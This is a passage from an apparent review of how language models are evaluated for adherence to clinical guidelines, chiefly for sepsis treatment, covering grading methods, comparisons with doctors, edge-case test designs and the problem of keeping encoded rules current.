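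Adherence ranged from 21.8% for Llama3-8B to 63.2% for GPT-5. On a subset of 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could cause severe harm within hours or days, every model's adherence was slightly lower, from 16.7% to 61.3%. In a separate task, the models had to find the recommendation in a complete conversation and name the guideline it came from. They found most of the recommendations but named the right guideline for only 4% to 30%, so a clinician auditing a model's advice can't rely on the source it cites.

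A model can score low in this test without giving bad advice. The judge looks for one recommendation in one reply, so a model that first asks a sensible question fails in the same way as one that recommends the opposite treatment. The overall rate also counts strong and conditional recommendations equally, although a good doctor will often depart from a conditional one. Conversely, a model that listed every possible treatment might score well, because no conversation tests whether it leaves out advice that doesn't apply.

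The researchers had clinicians and medical postgraduates score 600 of the replies to check the judge. The human graders could give 0, 0.5 or 1, while the judge could give only 0 or 1. Where the humans gave a clear 0 or 1, the judge agreed about 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa for those replies was 0.70, on a measure that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

That figure leaves out the replies that the humans scored 0.5, which made up about 44% of the sample. The judge passed 43% of these partial matches. By the humans' scores, counting partial matches as successes instead of failures would raise the sample's adherence rate by about 44 percentage points. How partial matches are counted therefore affects the rate more than the judge's errors on clear cases do. Two groups of human graders agreed fairly well (kappa 0.81), so the main problem is deciding what should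 count as adherence.

In one partial match, the guideline recommended tebentafusp, an eye cancer drug. The tested model mentioned only that immunotherapy might be an option, and the judge accepted this answer because tebentafusp is a type of immunotherapy. By the same standard, the judge could accept "give fluids" when the guideline recommends 30 mL/kg within three hours.

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* also used GPT-4o both as the judge and as one of the eight models it tested. A judge may favour answers written in its own style, but even with any such advantage, GPT-4o ranked only fifth for adherence.

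For rules with thresholds, it would be safer to have the grading model only extract the drug, dose and timing from the reply, along with the sentence they came from, and have code compare them with the rule. Evaluators could then check a sample of the extractions and count false passes and false failures separately.

The same distinction matters for automated audits of doctors' treatment. A system published in JAMA Network Open in June 2026 automates the 63-step review of a patient's record for SEP-1, the US quality measure for sepsis. Overall agreement with human reviewers is a weak test of any such system. If 80 of 100 records meet the measure, a program that passed every record would agree with the reviewers 80% of the time and find none of the 20 failures.

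### Using disagreement to find errors

Expert grading avoids some of these problems, but it is expensive. For *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), 13 oncologists read the notes of 121 lung-cancer patients and traced each patient's route through the US cancer guideline's decision tree. Each set of notes took 46.5 minutes on average, at $500 an hour.

The standard for comparison was the oncologists' routes rather than the treatments patients had received. Real treatment also depends on patients' preferences, available drugs and hospital protocols, so a treatment that differs from the guideline may still be right for the patient.

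The best models, o3 and GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort, chose the same final treatment as the oncologist for 36.4% of patients. Because a model can reach the right treatment through the wrong decisions, Unell and colleagues also measured how much of its path through the decision tree matched the oncologist's. GPT-5 had the highest path score, 0.483 out of 1. The researchers calculated both scores by comparing points on the tree, without an LLM judge, because a judge's answers can vary from run to run.

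The standard is uncertain. Two oncologists independently annotated 11 of the patients and chose the same final treatment for only seven (63.6%). With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 35% to 85%. A model that always matched one oncologist would probably disagree with another fairly often, so 100% isn't a realistic target on this test.

Unell and colleagues tested whether a model's agreement with itself could replace expert labels. They ran each model several times on the same notes and used its most frequent answer as the label if the runs agreed closely enough. Scores based on these labels ranked the eight model setups in nearly the same order as scores based on the oncologists' labels (a correlation of 0.88), with a typical error of about 8 percentage points.

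They also trained a small program to estimate whether a recommendation was correct. Its inputs were how often a model's answers agreed with each other and with other models' answers, along with the model's results on the substitute tests. On average, the program ranked a correct recommendation above an incorrect one about 80% of the time. Part of this success came from including Llama-3.3-70B, which was wrong so often that its errors were easy to predict.

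Disagreement between runs or models can help choose which cases an expert should check first, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Without expert labels, Unell and colleagues could detect only about 40% of the models' errors from inconsistency. A sepsis model trained on a faulty definition of septic shock would probably give the same wrong answer on every run. Several models could also agree on an outdated blood pressure target if they learned it from the same kind of text.

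### What doctors' adherence figures show

An adherence rate of 90% may sound poor for a model, but it is better than doctors' if they score 80% on the same measure. Doctors' scores, however, depend on the measure just as much as models' scores do. *Impact of the Japanese clinical practice guidelines for management of sepsis* (Ohbe, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2025) shows this with records of 213,099 patients with sepsis from 791 Japanese hospitals. The records contained enough information to assess adherence for 26 of the 118 questions in Japan's 2020 sepsis guideline. Each of the 26 had its own denominator, and adherence ranged from 0.5% to 98.7%. The table shows some of the results from after the guideline was published.

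| Recommendation | Patients counted | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Do not give atrial natriuretic peptide, a hormone, for kidney injury | 37,510 | 98.7% |
| Use norepinephrine rather than dopamine first | 27,322 | 93.5% |
| Use lactate to guide initial resuscitation | 28,344 | 82.3% |
| Take blood cultures | 68,512 | 81.7% |
| Examine the heart with ultrasound | 28,344 | 24.7% |
| Give hydrocortisone with fludrocortisone in shock that resists treatment | 3,310 | 0.7% |

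Adherence was generally high for recommendations against a treatment, because not giving the treatment counts as adherence. When a treatment is rarely used anyway, doctors can score high without knowing the guideline, and a model that recommended nothing would score just as high. Of the 26 recommendations, 24 were weak, so many of the departures may have been reasonable decisions rather than mistakes.

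The data can show which vasopressor doctors chose, but they also can't show how often doctors failed to start one, which is one of the most important failures. The database has no MAP or lactate results, so Ohbe and colleagues counted patients as having septic shock if they received a vasopressor on the first day. The denominator therefore leaves out patients with dangerously low blood pressure who never got a vasopressor.

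Requiring several treatments at once lowers the score sharply. Ohbe and colleagues cite an earlier study of 1,184 patients in 59 Japanese intensive care units, where doctors measured lactate in 96.9% of patients, gave the required fluid in 76.3%, gave vasopressors in 88.6% and repeated the lactate measurement in 90.0%. Only 3.5% of patients received the full six-hour bundle of care. A model's average over separate rules shouldn't be compared with an all-or-nothing figure like this.

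### Comparing a model and doctors on the same patients

The fairest comparison scores the doctor and the model on the same patients. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 493 patients admitted to a Bucharest hospital between 2020 and 2024, most of them with pneumonia. It compared the antibiotics doctors started in the first 24 hours with those a language model recommended later, when its advice could no longer affect their care.

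The preprint of the same study, *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (2026), identifies the model as GPT-5.2 and sets out the rules. These restrict three groups of broad-spectrum antibiotics that hospitals try to save for patients who need them: carbapenems, drugs against *Pseudomonas* bacteria, and drugs against MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus*. Using one without a listed justification counted as a violation. The justifications included septic shock, mechanical ventilation and a recent hospital stay, while drugs against MRSA required a record that the patient had carried MRSA before.

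Doctors broke at least one rule for 17.0% of patients and the model for 4.9%. Pairing the cases shows where they differed:

| | Model followed the rules | Model broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed the rules | 393 | 16 |
| Doctor broke a rule | 76 | 8 |

The model broke rules for a smaller share of patients than doctors did, partly because it used restricted antibiotics less often and partly because it used them more often in patients with a listed justification. Doctors gave at least one of these drugs to 58.6% of patients, and the model recommended one for 39.6%. Among the patients given or recommended one, doctors broke a rule for about 29% and the model for about 12%. If the model had broken rules at the doctors' 29% rate when recommending these drugs, it would have broken a rule for about 11.5% of all patients.

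These rules detect only overuse, so a model that never recommended an antibiotic would have had no violations. GPT-5.2 recommended none for five patients whom doctors had treated. Among the 158 patients whose laboratory results showed which antibiotics were active against their bacteria, the model's choice was active in about 70% and the doctors' choice in about 61%, which is somewhat reassuring. But these patients weren't a random sample, since doctors may order more tests for sicker patients, and a laboratory result doesn't show whether the patient would have recovered.

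The researchers also set the rules themselves, and the comparison favours the model in two ways. They treated a risk factor as absent if the record didn't mention it, although the doctor may have seen or heard about it at the bedside. The model could also receive information recorded at any time in the first 24 hours, but the doctor might have chosen the antibiotics in the first hour. Antonie and colleagues therefore interpret the result as closer agreement with their rules, not as better care.

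The 92 cases where only the doctor or only the model broke a rule would be the most useful to examine further. Specialists could review both prescriptions without knowing which was the model's, and decide whether each departure was a mistake, a justified exception or the result of a faulty rule.

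## Testing across patients and edge cases

An adherence rate is an average over the patients in the records. Few of those patients have a value exactly at a threshold, lack the one test result a rule depends on, or have refused intensive care, so a model can score above 95% and still handle most such cases badly. To check how a model handles them, a tester has to build test cases, usually by copying a patient's record and changing one detail.

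### Two opposite errors

A model misses a rule when it doesn't follow one that applies, for example by leaving out a vasopressor when mean arterial pressure (MAP) is 58 after plenty of fluid. It misses an exception when it follows a rule that the exception should have overridden, for example by recommending norepinephrine for a patient who has refused intensive treatment.

Current tests of sepsis models check for missed rules but largely not for missed exceptions. The rules that Wu and colleagues encoded for SepsisAgent list no exceptions, so their adherence measure counts the required treatment as a success regardless of the patient's other conditions. A model could ignore every case of heart failure and every refusal of treatment without lowering its score. Training a model to raise such a score could even make missed exceptions more common, because the fluid and vasopressor rules only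 ever reward giving treatment.

Six kinds of test cover both errors. Clinicians have to agree on the right answer to each case before the model sees it.

| Test | What the tester changes | Sepsis example | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | one value, across a threshold or into another unit | MAP of 64, 65 and 66; lactate of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 | the recommendation changes only where the rule does |
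| Missing data | whether a value is there, or how old it is | no lactate, or one from ten hours ago | the model asks for the value if it could change the answer |
| Exception | a fact that should suspend the rule | heart failure, kidney failure, a refusal | the rule holds in the original case and gives way in the copy |
| Conflict | a second rule that disagrees with the first | a fluid minimum and a lower fluid limit | the system follows a written priority or calls a clinician |
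| Repeat | nothing, the wording, or the length of the conversation | the same patient ten times, or after twelve updates | the same treatment |
| Swap | only age, sex, ethnicity or income | a man becomes a woman | the same treatment, unless the guideline itself uses the attribute |

No published study appears to have run any of these tests on a model that has to follow sepsis treatment rules. The closest work, by Staniek and colleagues, uses synthetic exceptions that change a SOFA score rather than a treatment. The evidence below comes from other medical tasks, and effect sizes may differ for decisions about fluids and vasopressors.

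### Boundary tests

The vasopressor rule requires the model to recommend a vasopressor at a MAP of 64 after adequate fluid, but doesn't apply at 65 or 66. The tester should score the three cases as a set, because a model that always recommends a vasopressor would pass the case at 64. If the hospital has adopted the guideline's lower range for patients aged 65 or over, the tester needs another set for them at MAPs of 59, 60 and 61.

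Rounding can make a model and a checking program apply a rule differently to the same patient. SepsisAgent's prompt prints MAP to one decimal place, so an average of 64.96 appears as 65.0. The rule would not apply at the rounded value given to the model, but a program using the unrounded value would require a vasopressor.

Testers also have to check the thresholds in their own answer key, because a wrong one marks down models that apply the correct threshold. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of a widely used test of medical calculation, fixed more than 20 errors in the programs that supplied the correct answers. One program gave a point in CURB-65, a pneumonia score, for blood urea nitrogen above 19 mg/dL instead of above 20. Another, for a bleeding score, gave 4 points instead of 6 at exactly 70 mg/dL. The SOFA program had the wrong ranges for vasopressor doses.

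A model should give the same recommendation when a lab value is converted to a different unit. A lactate of 2.0 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL, so if a hospital reports lactate in mg/dL, a model that assumes mmol/L could mistake an ordinary result for a catastrophic one. *Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models* (2025) reports that older ChatGPT models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) all answered "My blood sugar is 25, what should I do?" without asking for the unit. A reading of 25 is dangerously low in mg/dL and dangerously high in mmol/L.

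Newer systems still make errors of this kind. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) tested small open models on clinical calculations with the help of programs, then examined a sample of the remaining wrong answers. The models had invented unit conversions for values that didn't need them, or had picked the band next to the right one in a scoring table. None of the sampled errors came from a badly specified formula. A library of validated calculators made no errors on the 440 cases it covered, which is a good reason to convert units in code before passing the values to the language model.

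### Missing-data tests

A missing value matters only if it could change the answer. If a patient's MAP is 58 after 30 mL/kg of fluid, the vasopressor rule applies whatever the lactate is, and a model would be wrong to wait for the result before recommending norepinephrine. If the question is whether a patient on norepinephrine meets the Sepsis-3 criteria for septic shock, the answer can depend on the lactate. A good test includes both situations.

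In *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) did this with 16 clinical scores, each with a threshold for action. For every incomplete case, they worked out the lowest and highest total the patient could have. If both fell on the same side of the threshold, the model was supposed to answer; otherwise, it was supposed to choose "Unable to determine". They tested each model only on scores it had explained correctly. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the eight models. The arrows show the effect of a cautious prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and encouraged the model to admit uncertainty.

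| Model | Nothing missing | Missing item can't matter | Missing item decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 85% → 85% | 11% → 57% |
| o3-pro | 100% | 97% → 97% | 34% → 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% → 100% | 43% → 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 93% → 93% | 57% → 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 81% → 62% | 64% → 86% |

Guessing among the three options would have scored about 33% in the last column, so GPT-5.2's 11% means that it nearly always gave an answer it couldn't support. Caution helped, but Llama 4 Maverick also refused many questions it could have answered. The full benchmark has only 94 cases, and newer models may do better. Ordinary code can do the task perfectly, since it only has to calculate the two totals and compare them with the threshold.

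In most of the wrong answers that Watanabe and colleagues examined (102 of 125), the model had assumed a plausible value for the missing item. SepsisAgent's data pipeline also fills in missing values before the model receives the data, and the prompt doesn't mark them as substitutes. Deleting the lactate from the hospital record therefore wouldn't test how the model handles a missing value, because the prompt would still contain a lactate value. An old value wouldn't test how the model handles outdated results either, because the prompt doesn't show when the laboratory measured it.

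Labelling missing results is better, but a model can misinterpret the label. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) gave models records with entries such as "Lactate - Not measured". In one response, the model treated missing oxygen and white-cell results as protective because they might reflect stability or the absence of an active infection. This inference has some basis, since doctors order fewer tests for patients who look well. But in a patient with sepsis, a result may be missing because the laboratory hasn't processed the sample yet.

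The model also needs suitable responses to choose from. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested models on 200 diagnostic cases, letting them decide, request a specific piece of information or hand the case to a clinician. With these three options, Qwen made fewer wrong decisions but also fewer right ones than when it could only decide or abstain. For sepsis, the tester would also have to let the model start treatment and order the missing test at the same time.

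Grading can also distort the result. The full title of *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) says that judges from the same provider and human raters "change apparent safety". Under the paper's criterion, an open answer passes if it acknowledges that information is missing, expresses uncertainty or asks a clarifying question, so "more information would help" could pass. A stricter sepsis test could use a program to check whether the model requested lactate by name.

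### Exception tests

Testing whether a model follows an exception to a rule requires two copies of the same patient, one with the exception and one without. If the tester scored only the copy with heart failure, a model that always gives less than 30 mL/kg of fluid would pass, and a model that always gives 30 mL/kg would pass if the tester scored only the copy without it.

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) names heart failure and kidney injury as common conditions in sepsis that can limit the use of fluids and vasopressors. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), which used written cases to study how AI advice affects clinicians, includes a case that could serve as a test. The patient is a 71-year-old man with heart failure, chronic kidney disease and an infected gallbladder, who is on a ventilator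 and two vasopressors on his second day in intensive care. Over twelve hours, his blood pressure has dropped from 115/61 to 100/52, and his MAP from about 79 to 68. His legs are slightly swollen, and since the day before, staff have had to raise the pressure that holds his lungs open.

A tester could make a second version of this man without the heart failure, kidney disease, swelling and worsening lungs. If the model recommends the same large dose of fluid for both, it has failed to account for the facts that should have limited the dose. But the right dose is hard to agree on. The guideline lists no heart failure exception to its fluid advice, and the observational evidence doesn't clearly support one, so two specialists might reasonably want different doses for him.

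A refusal of treatment is easier to score, since no threshold can override it. The tester can put the refusal in a structured field in one copy of the case and in the middle of a long note in another. Comparing the model's answers shows whether it missed the refusal or found it and disregarded it.

The general evidence on unusual patients isn't encouraging. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on 32 real cases, which experienced professionals chose because each had a feature they expected to defeat pattern matching. The best system passed eight cases, and all seven failed the same eleven. However, these cases depend on reading medical images, and the systems often missed the same finding in the same image. Much of the failure may have been in spotting the exception in an image, which a dosing model that works from numbers doesn't have to do.

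### Conflict tests

Suppose a hospital encodes the guideline's 30 mL/kg as a minimum, and its kidney specialists add a limit of 20 mL/kg for patients on dialysis. The rules then require a 70 kg dialysis patient to get at least 2,100 mL and at most 1,400 mL. The system passes if it applies whichever rule the hospital has ranked higher, or reports the conflict to a clinician. It fails if it picks a dose and cites only the rule that the dose satisfies.

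Testers should include some cases where two rules seem to conflict but the system can follow both. For example, if the kidney specialists had asked for a reassessment after every 500 mL, the system could follow both rules and would not need to call a clinician.

SepsisAgent's fixed penalty gives no guidance here, because it doesn't rank one rule above another.

*A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) tested three commercial models on a patient with competing conditions. She was pregnant with twins and had asthma and pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). Asthma complicates the treatment because labetalol, a standard drug for pre-eclampsia, can narrow the airways. Experts scored the answers against a weighted checklist, and the Gemini and GPT models earned only 7% of the marks and Claude 12%. Across all five cases in the study, the models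 met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. With so few cases, and scores that cover the whole answer, the study doesn't show how often competing conditions caused the failures.

### Repeat tests

The simplest way to test consistency is to run the same case more than once. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave a clinical agent 16 invented patients ten times each and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions. Overall, the decision differed in 8.7% of pairs. The rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Precise criteria may make a model more consistent, although these two decisions also differ in other ways. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

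Taking the majority of five answers removed 39% of the disagreement among a model's repeated answers. Turning off random sampling removed all of it for three of the four models run locally, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave inconsistent answers.

Testers should run each task several times and compare the orders as well as the pass marks. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues ran 50 hospital-record tasks five times each on two small open models. With ordinary random sampling, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and the orders varied between runs in all 43. In 26 of them, it ordered something in some runs and nothing in others. The benchmark failed all five runs in 22 of the 43 tasks, so its marks did not show the variation there. With almost no randomness, the orders still varied in 11 of 21 tasks.

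SepsisAgent's rules could fail to detect the same variation. Low, medium, high and very high fluid all satisfy its early fluid rule, so a model that switched among these levels from run to run would still have perfect adherence to that rule.

Rewording a case can change the substance of a model's answer. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), reordering the sentences led a model to a false diagnosis, and changing words made it depart from the required output format. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that human decisions were less sensitive than those of language models to changes in gender and style. It also found that average treatment rates concealed the models' inconsistency, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

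Long conversations need a separate test because models tend to follow instructions less well as turns accumulate. The tester could present a MAP of 58 after adequate fluid at the first decision for one patient and at the twelfth for another, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Wu and colleagues give a single adherence rate for all steps, so readers can't tell whether SepsisAgent follows its rules less well on the second day. The conversations in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* have several turns, but the tested model writes only one reply, so they can't show a decline either.

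### Swap tests

Swapping some patient details should change the treatment. Changing a patient's age from 64 to 66 makes the guideline's lower MAP range apply, while changing it from 68 to 80 makes no difference under that rule. Sex can affect an obese patient's fluid dose because the usual formula for ideal weight gives a woman 4.5 kg less than a man of the same height, which means 135 mL less fluid at 30 mL/kg. A tester who expected identical doses would wrongly report this difference as a fault in the model.

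*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of emergency triage, has a good design to copy. It changes the patient's gender and first name but keeps the complaint, vital signs, history, drugs and allergies the same. It excludes cases involving pregnancy and other conditions that a gender swap would make implausible, which left 9,346 pairs.

Results from swap tests vary widely. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite triage audits in which swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of answers from five commercial models. Their own study of pain treatment covered 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of its 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race or sex showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. The choice of model mattered far more. The same White male patients received the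 higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. Young and Matthews don't treat the lack of significant differences between patient groups as proof of fairness, because in one part of the study they couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a demographic description to a medical question changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers. One model, OpenBioLLM, changed more than 60% of its answers for several of the descriptions.

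Income and insurance had smaller effects in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026). Mentioning a high-income neighbourhood changed 5.1% of a fine-tuned model's urgency ratings, and mentioning a low-income neighbourhood changed 4.0%. Stating the patient's race changed 3.4% to 4.8%, and mentioning commercial insurance changed 8.5%, nearly always towards less urgent care. Stating that the patient spoke English changed 19.0% of another model's ratings.

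These percentages mean little unless the tester also measures how often the same model changes its answer when the case is unchanged. Suppose a model recommends a vasopressor for a certain patient 90% of the time. Two runs on the same description will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If describing the patient as poor lowers the rate to 80%, the two versions will disagree 26% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). Repeat runs of each version disagree 18% and 32% of the time, respectively, an average of 25%, so the ten-point drop in treatment adds only one point of disagreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, in general, this added disagreement equals the square of the change in the treatment rate. Testers should therefore check which group received the treatment less often, and not just how often the answer changed.

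A tester could swap only two demographic details in the current SepsisAgent, age and sex. Its 42 variables don't include ethnicity or income, so it can't respond to them directly. If a hospital added doctors' notes to the prompt, the model could respond to any mention of ethnicity or income in them.

### Forty-eight hours of very high fluid

SepsisAgent chose very high fluid for the 76-year-old man at both hour 0 and hour 48, a failure that none of its rules covers. His lungs were a reason for caution from the start. The record shows him breathing 100% oxygen with a blood oxygen pressure of 107 mmHg. If both entries are right, their ratio indicates badly impaired lungs. The model did not mention this in its explanation at hour 0. The simulator predicted an oxygen saturation of 99.5% with low fluid and 90.2% with very high fluid, but the model justified very high fluid by citing the better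 lactate, blood pressure and urine output.

Those predictions were a weak basis for the choice. The simulator predicted that lactate would fall to 2.3 with low fluid, rise to 2.8 with medium and fall to 1.3 with very high. It predicted four-hour urine output of 56 mL, 1,719 mL and 679 mL for the same three doses. A steady increase in fluid is unlikely to produce such swings, so the model probably mistook noise for a treatment effect.

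By hour 48 his circulation had recovered, but his kidneys looked worse.

| | Hour 0 | Hour 48 |
|---|---|---|
| MAP (mmHg) | 69.8 | 86.5 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Urine in four hours (mL) | 600 | 185 |
| Fluid chosen | very high | very high |

The model wrote that there was no evidence of acute kidney injury. By the usual definition, a rise in creatinine of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours is enough for the diagnosis, and the patient's had risen by 0.5. The model had just simulated a medium fluid dose and had written that circulation would stay stable or improve under every option, so it had no stated reason to prefer the largest dose.

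Wu and colleagues omit the steps in between, so the total fluid dose is unknown. If the model chose very high fluid at all 13 decisions, and that level is close to the AI Clinician's typical top dose of 946 mL, the man would have received about 12 litres. The model couldn't have calculated this from the prompt, which records past treatment as levels, not millilitres.

No real patient was harmed, because the simulator generated all the values after the first set of measurements. It ended the case with the man well enough to leave intensive care. This outcome makes the example more worrying for training, because a model that practises on such a simulator can learn that giving fluid without limit is harmless.

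The rules set minimum treatment, and a builder could add an upper limit by requiring a clinician's approval for more than low fluid once MAP and lactate have been normal for two decisions in a row. Sivaraman and colleagues note that patients may later need diuretics to remove fluid, but SepsisAgent still couldn't recommend this because the lowest setting on its grid is no fluid.

One printed case can't show how often this happens, and in a different example Wu and colleagues present SepsisAgent as avoiding fluid overload where o3 with the simulator fails. A tester could find out how often it happens by checking how quickly the model reduces fluid for a few hundred patients who have recovered.

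### What the overdosing check counted

Wu and colleagues checked for overtreatment in the expert review of 241 episodes. The three general-purpose models with the simulator had overdosing rates of 7.1%, 7.8% and 10.3%, or about 17, 19 and 25 patients. SepsisAgent's rate was 0.8%, or about two patients.

That gap is too large to be due to chance, though with only two cases, SepsisAgent's true rate could be as high as about 3%. The comparison probably also favors SepsisAgent, because the other three models seem to have run without the guideline rules in their prompts.

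The experts reviewed only the decisions that the safety measure flagged. That measure ignores excess fluid, so they would never have seen a case like the 76-year-old man's. To find missed exceptions, they would have to read a random sample of decisions that satisfied every rule and judge whether the patient should have had the treatment. A sample of 200 would be a manageable start, and if the experts found no mistakes in it, the true error rate for such decisions would probably be below 1.5%.

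### Testing on other records

Wu and colleagues also ran SepsisAgent on 2,862 episodes from MIMIC-III, an older version of the research database they had trained it on. They report estimated policy value but no adherence rate, so the results don't show whether the model follows its rules as closely on the older records as on the newer ones. SepsisAgent scored 10.08 on the doubly robust estimate, compared with 9.91 for the AI Clinician and 5.90 for the doctors. WD3QNE, an earlier program, scored higher than SepsisAgent on one of the other two estimates.

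Both databases come from the same Boston hospital and overlap in time, so the test gives little evidence of how the model would do at a hospital with other habits, units and patients. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on MIMIC-III to propose sepsis treatments, then used it unchanged on 571 patients in a Beijing intensive care unit. Of the Beijing patients, 34% died, compared with 15% of the MIMIC-III patients. The language model stayed the same, but they refitted the numerical parts of the system that choose among its proposals. They too judged the treatments by estimated value, and in Beijing they evaluated only the vasopressor dose, so the results can't show whether a fluid rule would still work there.

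A hospital that adopts such a system can run the six tests on its own records before using the system for any patient. It should run the boundary and missing-data tests first, because hospital databases differ most often in their units, rounding and handling of missing results.

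## Keeping the rules current and letting clinicians override them

An encoded rule can become wrong when the guideline it came from is revised. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign published a new edition of its adult guidelines in March 2026. SepsisAgent appeared two months later with rules from the 2021 edition, so one of its main thresholds was already out of date. This is hard to avoid when a system takes months to build, and it will happen again with the next edition.

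### A 78-year-old with a MAP of 62

Suppose a 78-year-old woman with sepsis has a MAP of 62 mmHg after 30 mL/kg of fluid and is not on a vasopressor. Her lactate is falling and she is passing urine, so her doctor decides to watch her closely instead of starting norepinephrine, and a model recommends the same.

The rule Wu and colleagues list beside their adherence measure calls for a vasopressor if MAP stays below 65 after adequate fluid, whatever the patient's age. They don't publish the formula behind the score, but a checker that applied the rule as written would count the recommendation as a violation, even though it fits the current 2026 edition, which suggests a range of 60 to 65 for patients of her age.

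The new edition doesn't completely settle her case. The panel's lower range is for adults with septic shock, and under the Sepsis-3 criteria a patient who doesn't need a vasopressor isn't in septic shock. One of the recommendations listed by SCCM, on giving antibiotics in ambulances, uses the term more loosely to mean sepsis with low blood pressure. The panel also suggests a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low after fluid, but doesn't specify how low. Still, it would be odd to start a drug to raise a pressure that the panel would accept in a patient already receiving it. A doctor who started norepinephrine because her skin was mottled would also have good grounds, so at her age neither starting the drug nor withholding it should count as a violation when her pressure is between 60 and 65.

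Correcting the rule could also change how the model compares with doctors. SepsisAgent's adherence was 3.2 percentage points higher than that of the doctors' recorded treatments. If the score covers all of the roughly 8,400 steps, that is a difference of about 270 steps, and the doctors had about 440 violations in total. If about 270 of those violations came from leaving older patients at 60 to 64 without a vasopressor, the correction would raise the doctors' adherence to SepsisAgent's level, assuming that SepsisAgent's own score stayed the same. The paper doesn't report how many there were, but Wu and colleagues could find out by rescoring the same recommendations, with no retraining.

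An evaluator also has to choose which edition of the guideline to score against. Doctors' past decisions are best judged by the edition in force at the time, but a hospital deciding whether to install a model needs the model's score under the current edition.

### Advice from superseded editions

Thresholds are easier to inspect in a list of rules than in a language model that learned them in training. In the Google study of BMJ Best Practice described earlier, models often gave outdated advice when they had no guideline text, and they did even worse when the prompt contained a superseded edition.

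Guideline publishers can handle part of this problem themselves. In December 2026 the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), which writes US cancer guidelines, launched an AI chat tool that answers only from the NCCN's own text. A publisher knows when an edition changes and can replace the text the same day, so hospitals don't have to maintain copies. The tool could still misapply current text to a patient, as the models in the Google study sometimes did.

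### What an update costs by route

The work needed to add the lower range for older patients depends on where the rule is.

| Location of the rule | What the builder changes | What the builder retests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | one line, which now mentions age | the full set of cases, because new wording can affect unrelated answers |
| Separate code | one branch for patients aged 65 or over | cases on both sides of each threshold, and a replay of old records |
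| Training | the instructions for writing examples, the examples and the penalty | everything, on a new model |

Editing a prompt takes minutes, and testing the edit needn't cost much. Wu and colleagues paid about $0.31 per episode to run Gemini-3-Flash with their simulator, so repeating all 725 test episodes would cost about $225. SepsisAgent itself takes 6.1 seconds per decision, so running the whole test one decision at a time would take about 14 hours. The time clinicians spend agreeing on the new wording will probably cost more than the computing.

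Code is easier to check than a prompt. A programmer can run the old and new versions on last year's records and list every patient whose result changed. For this update, the list should contain only patients aged 65 or over with a MAP from 60 to just under 65. Anyone else on it points to a mistake. The same comparison is less informative for a prompt, because a language model's answers can vary between runs even when nothing has changed.

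Retraining takes by far the most work. Wu and colleagues ran SepsisAgent's three training stages on eight H200 graphics processors but don't report how long this took.

Finding the outdated examples would also be difficult, because the old threshold can appear in the reasoning for patients whose treatment it didn't affect. In the printed case of the 76-year-old man, the reasoning describes his MAP of 69.8 as above "the critical threshold of 65 mmHg". Any example about an older patient could contain a similar sentence. The mean age in SepsisAgent's records was 61.9 for survivors and 68.0 for patients who died, so the builder might have to check about half of the 100,000 or so examples. The one benefit of rewriting them is that GPT-4.1 would no longer have to generate a made-up justification for breaking the rule when a doctor hadn't given a vasopressor to an older patient with a MAP of 62.

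Changing SepsisAgent's vasopressor rule also means editing the instructions for writing examples, the prompt, the training penalty and the adherence measure. If a hospital edited only the prompt, the model would be prompted with the new threshold but trained and scored on the old one. It would be safer to keep each rule in a single file, with its threshold, guideline edition and the approving clinician's name, and to generate the prompt's wording and the checking code from that file.

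Some of the guideline's advice can't be added to SepsisAgent by changing a threshold. SCCM suggests adding a second drug, vasopressin, when a patient needs escalating doses of norepinephrine. SepsisAgent converts all vasopressors into an equivalent dose of norepinephrine, so it can't recommend one drug over another. The guideline also advises clinicians to tailor fluid to the patient after the first bolus instead of continuing until lactate is normal. SepsisAgent's training reward gives points for every fall in lactate, so following that advice would mean changing the reward.

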